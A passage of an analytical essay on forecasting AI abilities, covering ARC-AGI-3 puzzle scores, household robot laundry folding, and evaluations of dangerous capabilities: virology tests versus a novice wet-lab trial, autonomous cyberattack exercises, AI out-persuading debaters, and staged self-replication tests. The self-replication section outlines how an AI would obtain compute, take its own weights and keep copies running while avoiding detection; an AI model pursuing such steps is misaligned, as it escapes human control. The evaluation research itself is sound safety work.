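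Part of the explanation was how the foundation ran the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two scores may come from different sets of games. Still, a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also find these games hard.

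GPT-6 Astra showed the same effect in September. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, the setup that allows a fair comparison between companies, and 99.9% with OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning.

The opposite mistake is to assume that tasks AI fails at early will stay hard for it. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made a version of this mistake. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that before the launch, they expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. They thought even an AI that solved a game would have to explore much more than a person. About six months later, in the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

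In July, Alberto made a better forecast by looking only at AI scores. The record had risen from 0.43% to 1.5% to 7.8% within about three months, and he remarked that extending the line would lead one to expect AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. He was half joking, and three points are weak evidence of a trend. But one of the two September scores met his forecast almost four months early, and the other was well over halfway to saturation.

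It is less clear how far this new ability extends. The foundation suspects that companies, deliberately or not, had trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the ARC-AGI code for matching numbers to colours, though its instructions never mentioned that code. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles, train it on the solutions that a program confirms, and repeat the process.

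Similar doubts apply to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which the model improved over its predecessor much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a Witness game with common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games having produced part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain, though one small private test can't establish that.

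ARC Prize considers Astra's result a step change, but doesn't claim that Astra can learn everything a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do all day.

### Simple shapes in pictures

A model that receives a grid as numbers doesn't need vision, but models that take in pictures have often failed on very simple figures. In 2024, leading ones still made frequent mistakes about whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. Models had similar trouble in 2026 with BabyVision's mazes and the rotated shapes in the children's tests.

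These failures deserve the same caution as the early ARC-AGI scores, since models have already become much better at reading clocks. But success on the grid puzzles doesn't show that a model can see well. Astra's notes described each game using coordinates for the objects and short formulas for the moves. That works well once a system has the objects' positions, but getting those positions may be the hard part of a BabyVision maze.

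### What it takes to fold a shirt

Clothes are much harder than a grid to reduce to numbers. Three numbers describe where a rigid box is, and three more describe how it is turned. A shirt can bend anywhere, so even a crude description that tracks 100 points on the cloth needs 300 numbers. When the shirt is crumpled in a heap, most of those points are hidden.

A person folds a T-shirt in about eight seconds without thinking about it. Robots In Life's *The Folding Problem* says a robot has to recognise the parts of the shirt, predict how the cloth will move, control the force of its grip and plan the next fold, all at once. Its grippers must pinch one layer without catching the one beneath, and pull hard enough to flatten the shirt without dragging it off the table.

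Homes vary more than factories. A factory can arrange its conveyor belts and lighting to suit a robot, but people buy different clothes and move their furniture. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) think the main obstacle for household robots is coping with new objects and places. They think speed matters little in homes, because the owner can leave the robot to work alone.

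Training data is also expensive, since robots learn largely from people demonstrating each task on real objects. The start-up Physical Intelligence used data from about 104 homes to teach a model to tidy bedrooms. Practice is slow too. In one test, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours. At that rate, folding a million would take over three years. By contrast, the engine behind the ARC-AGI-3 games was built to run at least 1,000 frames per second, so a single copy can produce a million frames in 17 minutes. More robots would shorten the wait, but someone has to buy them and crumple the napkins again for further practice.

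### What robots could do by early 2026

Robots have become better at folding. Slashdot's *The Difficulty of Creating a Laundry-folding Robot*, from 2022, reports that Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley spent years teaching a robot to fold a towel, and cut the time from 20 minutes to a minute and a half. Rivière and Denain collected the following results on folding, and two on other delicate handwork.

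| Developer and task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA Robotics, napkins | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 5 times slower than people on simple items such as towels |
| Physical Intelligence, harder items such as jeans | 75% | At least 10 times slower |
| ByteDance, threading shoelaces | 83% | About 5 times slower |
| Physical Intelligence, a set of difficult tasks such as turning a key | 52% on average | About 5 times slower with the key |

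If errors are independent, a robot with a 95% success rate has only a 36% chance of folding 20 T-shirts without a failure (0.95^20 = 0.36), although a household may not mind refolding one. DYNA's robot folded 850 napkins a day, or about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would need a minute per napkin, so either the folds were elaborate or the comparison underestimated human speed. DYNA's improved model folds about 40 shirts an hour, or one every 90 seconds.

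The strongest evidence from outside a laboratory is DYNA's work for commercial clients. Its robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels are more uniform than a family's washing, though. For varied clothing, the best evidence is a Physical Intelligence model that folded 50 items it had never seen before in a home that was new to it.

Nearly all these figures come from the companies that make the robots. Rivière and Denain reviewed the published evidence and interviewed roboticists, which is a useful check but no substitute for independent testing. They also point out that videos can hide a robot's limitations. Companies often speed up the footage, and 1X's $20,000 robot Neo didn't appear to be acting autonomously when it watered plants. Loki Robotics, whose cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, acknowledged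 that people had to take over by remote control in many unusual cases.

Of the six chores in the review, robots had made the most progress on folding laundry and tidying a bedroom. They had shown most of the required skills under controlled conditions, but nobody was selling a robot that did the whole job in ordinary homes. Robots were further behind on watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash, and furthest behind on cooking. No robot had made a pasta dish from start to finish, or taken a trash bag out of its bin and tied it shut.

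Some physical work that people find much harder than household chores was already routine for machines. Commercial robots inspected cables and pipelines on the seabed, a job that otherwise takes trained divers or remotely operated vehicles. In warehouses, robotic arms picked up items as different as books and bags of sweets, and roboticists put the reliability of such systems above 99%. Human difficulty is therefore a poor guide even among physical tasks. It seems to work better within laundry, where robots managed napkins before T-shirts and T-shirts before jeans, though nobody has measured how hard people find each one.

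Rivière and Denain argue that robots have succeeded at moving around because the task leaves room for error. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. Simulated practice also carries over to the real world more reliably for moving around than for handling objects.

These results date from February 2026, and robots have probably improved since. ARC-AGI-3 had not even come out at that point.

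### Forecasts for home robots

Older forecasts of robot housework, such as Moravec's for 2010 and the 2021 date for laundry folding in Grace's first survey, were mostly too early. More recent ones are still open. In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* to answer about 30 questions on what AI would do by 2027 and 2030, including whether people would be able to buy a robot that does their laundry. This is a demanding test because a laboratory demonstration doesn't satisfy it, and doing the laundry presumably also includes loading the machine and moving wet clothes, which the folding demonstrations leave out.

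It is too early to score the answers, but *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) found that when questions asked for a range, readers made theirs much too narrow. A question about programming contests asked for a range with a 90% chance of being right, but readers' ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right, whatever happened. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, among both enthusiasts and sceptics, so very confident answers about the laundry robot probably deserve little weight too.

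Traders on *By 2030, Humanoid Robots can Fold laundry*, a prediction market, gave a 66% chance in April 2025 that humanoid robots would fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee by 2030. Robots would have to become much faster than they were in early 2026 to meet that standard. A pair of arms fixed to a table would not count, however well they folded. The comments suggest that videos influenced the price. One trader wrote that a demonstration by the robot maker Figure had convinced them, while another warned that a demonstration under discussion was remotely controlled.

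A home robot also needs an acceptable price. Rivière and Denain think a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market even at about $20,000. In early 2026, Neo was on sale for that price but hadn't shown it could do this, while Figure's more capable robot cost $130,000. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all of a person's abilities to 100 million or more affordable robots.

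### Why chores have resisted

Lack of effort can't be the main reason that automating laundry is taking so long. Consumers name laundry and kitchen cleaning as the chores they most want robots to do, and several well-funded companies have worked on folding. Neglect is a more plausible explanation for trash bags, since no one seems to have tried getting a robot to close one. One could test this by giving a capable team a few months and an ordinary budget for demonstrations of a neglected chore like this one. If the robot soon did it as well as robots fold T-shirts, neglect would have been the main obstacle.

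The evidence for the scarce-data explanation is stronger. After training on about 104 homes, Physical Intelligence's tidying model did almost as well in new homes as a model trained in those homes. The Toyota Research Institute also found that training on many tasks matched or beat training on a single task in nearly every case it tried. Scarce data would also explain why AI improved so much faster on the grid puzzles, since a program can generate millions of new puzzles and check every answer. But the chores with the most data also get the most attention from engineers, so the two explanations are hard to separate by looking at finished products. Researchers could separate them by training the same model on data from 10, 100 and 1,000 homes, with everything else unchanged. If failures in unfamiliar homes fell steadily, more data would solve much of the problem.

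If the evolutionary explanation is right, robots should lag behind people most at the oldest skills, even with plenty of data. Current results don't clearly show this pattern. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that plug in connectors on flexible cables, a skill with no evolutionary history. But Amazon's robot Vulcan picks up soft and fragile items at close to human speed, even though careful grasping is an ancient skill. Both robots work in surroundings designed for them, which may affect their performance more than the age of the skill does.

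A fairer comparison would use many pairs of manual tasks that need similar precision, each pairing a skill that is old in evolutionary terms with a new one, such as picking soft fruit and plugging in a cable. Robots would get the same number of demonstrations for each task and be compared with people new to both. If robots fell further behind people on the old skill in most pairs, evolution would explain part of the difficulty that the amount of data doesn't. If the gaps were about equal, a forecaster could ignore the age of a skill and look at how much data robots have for it and how much error it allows.

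## Forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive

A wrong forecast of when AI will be able to help with weapons or cyberattacks could leave governments unprepared, or lead them to restrict a useful technology years too early, whereas a wrong forecast of when robots will fold laundry does little harm.

A dangerous capability is one that would let an AI system, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. *PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI safety risks, covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-proliferation (a system making copies of itself and keeping them running). OpenAI also tracked persuasion as a risk until April 2025.

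People use human difficulty to guess how close AI is to dangerous capabilities, and they can reach opposite conclusions, either of which would be reasonable about a person. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount letters may decide that it can't be anywhere near helping with a weapon, while someone who reads that a chatbot outscored virologists on a test may decide that it already can.

### Virology on paper

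The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about what has gone wrong in an experiment. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team by April 2025, at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

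We would expect this if the respondents were thinking about how few people could match a top team of virologists. But they may not have known how well existing models did, since o3 reached that level within months of the survey.

The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched the top team on the test.

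Whether AI outscored experts in 2025 depended on the test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares several OpenAI models, including o3, on two sets of questions about fixing failed experiments. All of them beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions, but fell short of the median expert's score of 42% on 108 questions about common laboratory procedures. A model can outscore experts and still often give bad advice, since experts get more than half of these questions wrong.

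Models soon did better than that. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, found that the best systems scored almost 90% higher than experts on the institute's own troubleshooting questions. The experts scored 44%, so the best systems must have scored about 83%.

### Novices in a laboratory

A test score is weak evidence of whether AI can help someone without training. Early studies of that question looked only at plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an experiment by the research organisation RAND, in which 45 people worked in groups on plans for a biological attack. Groups with AI and the internet did not score significantly higher than groups with the internet alone.

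Later studies of written work found large effects. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI let people with little bioscience training perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks.

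In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to work with real cells. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions for reaching them.

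The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group could use o3, which had matched top virologists on a test, and other leading models from mid-2025, all without safety filters. The group did much worse than it should have if outscoring experts on a test meant that a model could guide a beginner through the work.

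The trial had so few successes that the data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it doesn't show that AI was useless. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis of all the tasks together, added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

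Beginners struggled partly because they couldn't tell good advice from bad. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, which an expert might have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone than by reading a description. The participants may also have used AI poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture.

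Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful at cell culture. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. It had published few details of those studies at the time, and the link may arise because more determined people also ask more questions.

The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, so the trial's results are a poor guide to what a beginner could do with the much stronger models of late 2026.

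### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports these median forecasts of how many participants would complete all three tasks.

| Group | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
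| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on the written test, but they overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The surveys were separate, so different people may have made the two mistakes. Still, human projection would produce both. Someone who thinks top virologists are very hard to match will expect AI to take a long time to match them. Someone who then learns that AI has done so will expect it to teach beginners well.

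The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed. But their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the 1.4 that the later analysis estimated, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The comparison is noisy because there were only 17 virologists, but it suggests that people who do a task every day may misjudge how hard it is for others.

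The trial's designers also misjudged how hard the tasks would be for beginners. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the three tasks. They had also expected beginners to find cell culture difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. A forecast based on human difficulty can therefore be wrong because people misjudged how hard the task is for humans.

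After seeing the results, forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. That growth is much slower than the rise in AI's test scores. The forecasts could be right if a lack of hand skills holds beginners back, but the forecasters had just seen one low number and may have kept their estimates too close to it.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% after. Experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists, which it had done by then. The two studies asked different people slightly different questions, but apparently the second group either hadn't heard about the test result or didn't think it meant much.

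### Cyberattacks measured in human hours

In cybersecurity, an AI system can do the whole job itself, without needing a beginner to carry it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long the tasks a system completes would take a human expert, as METR does for software. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in practice systems. Over a third of the task times come from timing experts, and the rest are estimates.

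The institute focuses on the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes at that success rate.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 5.9.

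Both doubling times soon looked too long. In mid-2025, the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of a little over an hour. Getting from one hour to eight takes three doublings, which would end in mid-2027 at 8 months each or in late summer 2026 at 4.7 months each. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few to give a precise horizon, and the institute says that its trend lines aren't predictions. But a government that had planned around the 8-month figure would have been about a year late.

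Human difficulty was a fairly good guide to the order in which AI learned cyber tasks. The institute also grades tasks by the experience they require, from apprentice tasks (1 to 3 years) to expert tasks (at least 10 years). The best models began to solve apprentice tasks well before expert ones. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. The order is only approximate. The institute adds that AI still has trouble with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard.

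#### Thirty-two steps

Single tasks are easier than a real attack, which may take dozens of steps across many computers. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best models still struggled with multi-step exercises of this kind. About four months later, it was clear that capable AI attackers were not far off, despite those results.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version soon finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second exercise that no model had solved before.

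Repeated failure at a long task can be a poor guide to how far a system is from succeeding, because errors build up over many steps. If a system has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, it will finish the whole attack only 3% of the time, so ten attempts will probably all fail. At 96.3% per step it will finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it will finish 60% of the time. A forecaster who counts only completed attacks will see almost no progress for a long while and then very rapid progress, even if the chance per step improves slowly.

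The simulated network in the exercise had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The 20-hour figure is also for an undefended network, and a person who had to stay hidden might need much longer.

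#### Forecasts of hacking scores

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. When they answered, the top score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the actual score was 82%.

Some forecasters who gave reasons said they expected the benchmark to be hard, so they may have been assuming that AI would struggle with what humans find difficult. Others thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. The rest of the survey offers little evidence of forecasters relying on human difficulty. Those who did would probably have underestimated AI on advanced mathematics and overestimated it on simple computer tasks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right (40%, against an actual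 40.7%), and the median for OSWorld's simple computer tasks was too low (60%, against 72.6%).

These forecasters knew the current scores and only had to predict about a year ahead, so they had less need to rely on how hard tasks are for humans. The experts who forecast the date of the virology result had been asked about a much longer period.

### Out-arguing debate champions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied persuasion directly instead of asking models questions about it. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

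| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI in the same study | About 12.9 points |

The debaters' result rose to 9.7 points after coaching against the AI, though the improvement could have been chance. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

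The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A language model can easily produce 294 relevant words in a second, which no person can do, so the rarity of great debaters had little bearing on how soon AI would beat them.

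Here, outscoring experts is much stronger evidence of a real ability than it is in biology, because the test was to change real people's minds. But the test still differed from mass persuasion. Participants had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas most voters can close the chat. The main measure was also taken immediately afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute also found that people who researched political topics with AI ended up with almost the same mix of true and false beliefs as people who searched the internet, but that study tested chatbots that people consulted for information, not ones instructed to persuade.

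### Copying itself

To replicate itself, an AI would have to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers set by training), install them on another computer and keep the copy running. The UK AI Security Institute tests simplified versions of these steps. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such tests, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

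Here too, a model must complete every stage, so a 60% chance at each of four would give it only a 13% chance of succeeding overall. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. In the real world they would also have to avoid detection, so in December 2025 the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed.

An AI's failure at something people find easy is reassuring only if the harmful task requires that ability and neither a tool nor a human helper can supply it. One of the tests involves passing the identity checks that banks require, which most adults manage without much thought. If a system can't pass them and has no other way to get money, this one weakness could stop it, however good it is at programming. Miscounting letters wouldn't stop it, because no stage of the task depends on counting them.

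### Thresholds set by novices and experts

AI companies often use human skill levels to define in advance which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was rated "high" for weapons risk if it enabled "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a weapons threat, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025.

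| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Biological, chemical and other weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Acting independently | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The forecasters were most surprised by AI's ability to help with weapons. Many had argued that AI would not give non-experts much useful help, and Epoch AI counts this as a mistake because GPT-5.2 seems to have met OpenAI's standard for such help. The laboratory trial makes it less clear that they were wrong. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the trial and may be more helpful. But a company's rating of its own model is a judgment about risk, and a cautious company may raise the rating before anyone has shown that beginners succeed more often with the model's help.

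*AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* lists the usual evidence for judging whether a model has reached a threshold: benchmarks, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, and simulated trials with novices. These kinds of evidence can conflict for the same model. For example, o3 matched top virologists but did not make beginners more likely to finish the laboratory work.

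A threshold based on expert performance measures what the AI can do alone. In biology, AI may cross it before becoming dangerous, because knowing the answer is only part of the work and a person still has to do the rest. In persuasion, AI could become dangerous before crossing it. A regulator who compared single replies from AI and champion debaters, at equal length and speed, would have found a tie, although the AI was clearly more persuasive when it wrote as it normally does. An AI hacker with only an apprentice's skill could also be dangerous if someone ran thousands of copies.

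A threshold based on novices is closer to the harm that people worry about, but "novice" is vague. Half of the participants in the trial studied biology or a related field, and they had a stocked laboratory and eight weeks. People with no background in biology and only a garage to work in would presumably do worse. The threshold should therefore specify the kind of person, their time and equipment, and how much more often they must succeed with AI than without it.

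*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers one way to choose that last number. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that it also shows significant effects in a study of the other steps in an attack. The report puts the expected toll at about 10,000 deaths a year, with high uncertainty.

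The models of mid-2025 probably fell short of the report's 10-point threshold for beginners like those in the laboratory trial. The trial had too few participants to rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but doubling a rate of 6.6% adds less than 7 percentage points. A standard formula for the difference between two percentages also gives an upper limit of about 7 points. The trial's tasks were also simpler than making influenza from start to finish.

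A serious disadvantage of laboratory evidence is that it comes late. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. A written test takes far less time. It seems sensible to let a high test score trigger temporary precautions and to use trials to decide whether to keep them, as long as nobody takes the score alone to show that the danger has arrived.

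### Separating a test score from a real ability

A larger trial with current models would help most in biology. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. They should also add a third group that can text questions to a human expert. If that group also did badly, the main obstacle would be the beginners' manual skill, and better AI advice would change little. If it did well while the AI group did not, the obstacle would be the AI's advice, which could improve with the next model.

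In cybersecurity, the most important comparison is between performance on defended and undefended networks. The UK AI Security Institute plans exercises with active monitoring and responses to attacks. Professionals should attempt the same exercises so that human times are measured rather than estimated. If defending the network reduced AI systems' success rate by a far larger proportion than professionals', the hours on the current scale would overstate how dangerous the AI systems are.

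To test persuasion, researchers could contact people again after several weeks, and use messages that people are free to ignore. They could also give each side of an argument an AI, since the effects might largely cancel out. To test self-replication, they should run the stages as one continuous attempt on a sealed network, because separate scores don't show how often a system fails when its earlier mistakes carry over into later stages.

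Surveys could ask forecasters for two dates for each capability, one for when AI will reach a given test score and one for when it will achieve a given result in a realistic trial. In biology, one panel predicted that the test score would come later than it did, and another overestimated the trial result. If the same people made both errors, they would be judging AI as they would a person, first assuming that it couldn't match experts on the test and then, once it had, that it could do everything else an expert can.

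## Whether anything predicts machine difficulty better

Proposed alternatives to human difficulty for ranking how hard tasks are for AI include how easy an answer is to check, how much training data exists, and ratings that split a task's difficulty into parts. Almost any rule can fit results its author already knows, so it matters whether the rule was stated before the outcomes it explains.

### Checkable answers

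In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He judges this by five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is
- checking an answer takes seconds
- a checker can handle many answers at once
- the result of the check closely follows the answer's real quality
- it is easy to rank answers from better to worse

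Some tasks, like Sudokus, are hard to do but easy to check. Others, like adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Testing a new diet takes years, far longer than proposing one. Preparation can make checking easier, for example when someone writes an answer key for a contest or tests for a program.

Karpathy gave a similar rule in *Verifiability*, which Willison (2025) dates to 16 November. He asked whether an AI system can practise the task, which means starting again after each attempt, making many attempts and getting an automatic score for each. He expected AI to improve quickly at mathematics and programming, and more slowly at creative work, strategy and common sense.

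By then AI had already won its olympiad gold medal, so Karpathy was partly explaining a known result. Wei also relied mainly on past results, pointing out that AI had solved most of the benchmarks people had proposed. But he noted that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. If so, well-known benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to check.

Wei did predict that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years". This is hard to refute, because a defender can say that a problem still open after ten years wasn't solvable. Still, events since then fit both men's rules well. In 2026, AI proved open mathematical conjectures in a form that a computer could check, and it improved quickly at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which a program can restart and score. Judging by human difficulty, we would have expected AI to do well at the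 games years before it proved the conjectures.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because a task can be easy to check even if nobody has built a checker for it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach repeats Karpathy's example of models that excel at mathematics but get confused about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is very easy to check, because the car has to be there too. Perhaps no developer had thought to train models on such questions.

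A model can also get better at a task by practising on related tasks whose answers can be checked. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own test, such as a program with test cases, from problems that only resemble others with known answers. An open conjecture has no answer key, for example, but a model can practise on thousands of contest problems that do. A forecaster therefore has to predict which checkers people will build and how much the practice will help on problems that can't be checked.

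### The amount of training data

A forecaster could instead count how many examples of a task a system can learn from. This rule would have predicted essays early and household robots late, which is roughly what happened. It also explains why AI could write a high-school history essay by 2023, two years before the olympiad gold medal, since models had been trained on an enormous number of essays. Checkability would have predicted the reverse order, because an essay is harder to grade than a contest problem.

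Founder Collective, an investment firm, describes Wei's contrast between AI's skill at contest mathematics and its trouble translating rare languages such as Tlingit, which is spoken in Alaska and Canada. The firm attributes the difference to how easily the results can be checked. But models translate French well, even though a translation from French is no easier to check automatically than one from Tlingit. A more likely explanation is that there is much more French text.

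Training data is hard to measure, however, because AI companies rarely publish what they train on. It is also unclear what should count as an example. Few people write down how many r's a word contains, but a short program could produce a billion such statements overnight. People also explained most of the cases that support the rule, including this one about translation, only after seeing the results.

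### Erdil's proposal

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published before the olympiad result, Erdil (2025) argued that extrapolating from current systems works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. As evidence, he showed a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, all of which had become central by 2025.

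For tasks beyond current systems, Erdil would judge difficulty by how much computation the brain uses, how much data is available and how hard it is to tell whether an attempt succeeded. He concludes, as in his 2024 essay, that AI mainly lacks learning algorithms as good as the brain's.

He then made a rough estimate of when AI might find them. Evolution can't have used more than about 10^45 operations in its search, and AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30. He assumed the amount needed was equally likely to fall in any of the 15 to 19 factors of ten in between. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those factors, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. Erdil rounded this to 20%, then halved it because the model may be wrong, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is significantly higher, since developers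 can make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

That estimate gives a date but not the order in which AI will match people at different tasks. He expects AI to match people first where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms, which again puts scientific reasoning before perception and movement. Other researchers, by contrast, had treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a job would resist automation by language models.

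Erdil deserves credit for a real forecast, since he wrote this in March 2025, four months before the gold medal and 18 months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The forecast is only partly right so far, because AI agents still failed at open-ended research in the summer of 2026. It is also too vague to rank most tasks, because Erdil doesn't say how to weigh easily obtained feedback against scarce data, and nobody can measure an algorithmic disadvantage except by watching AI fail.

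### Rating a task on several scales

Demand scales give much more exact measurements. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* presents 18 rubrics that each grade a question from 0 to 5 or more on one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

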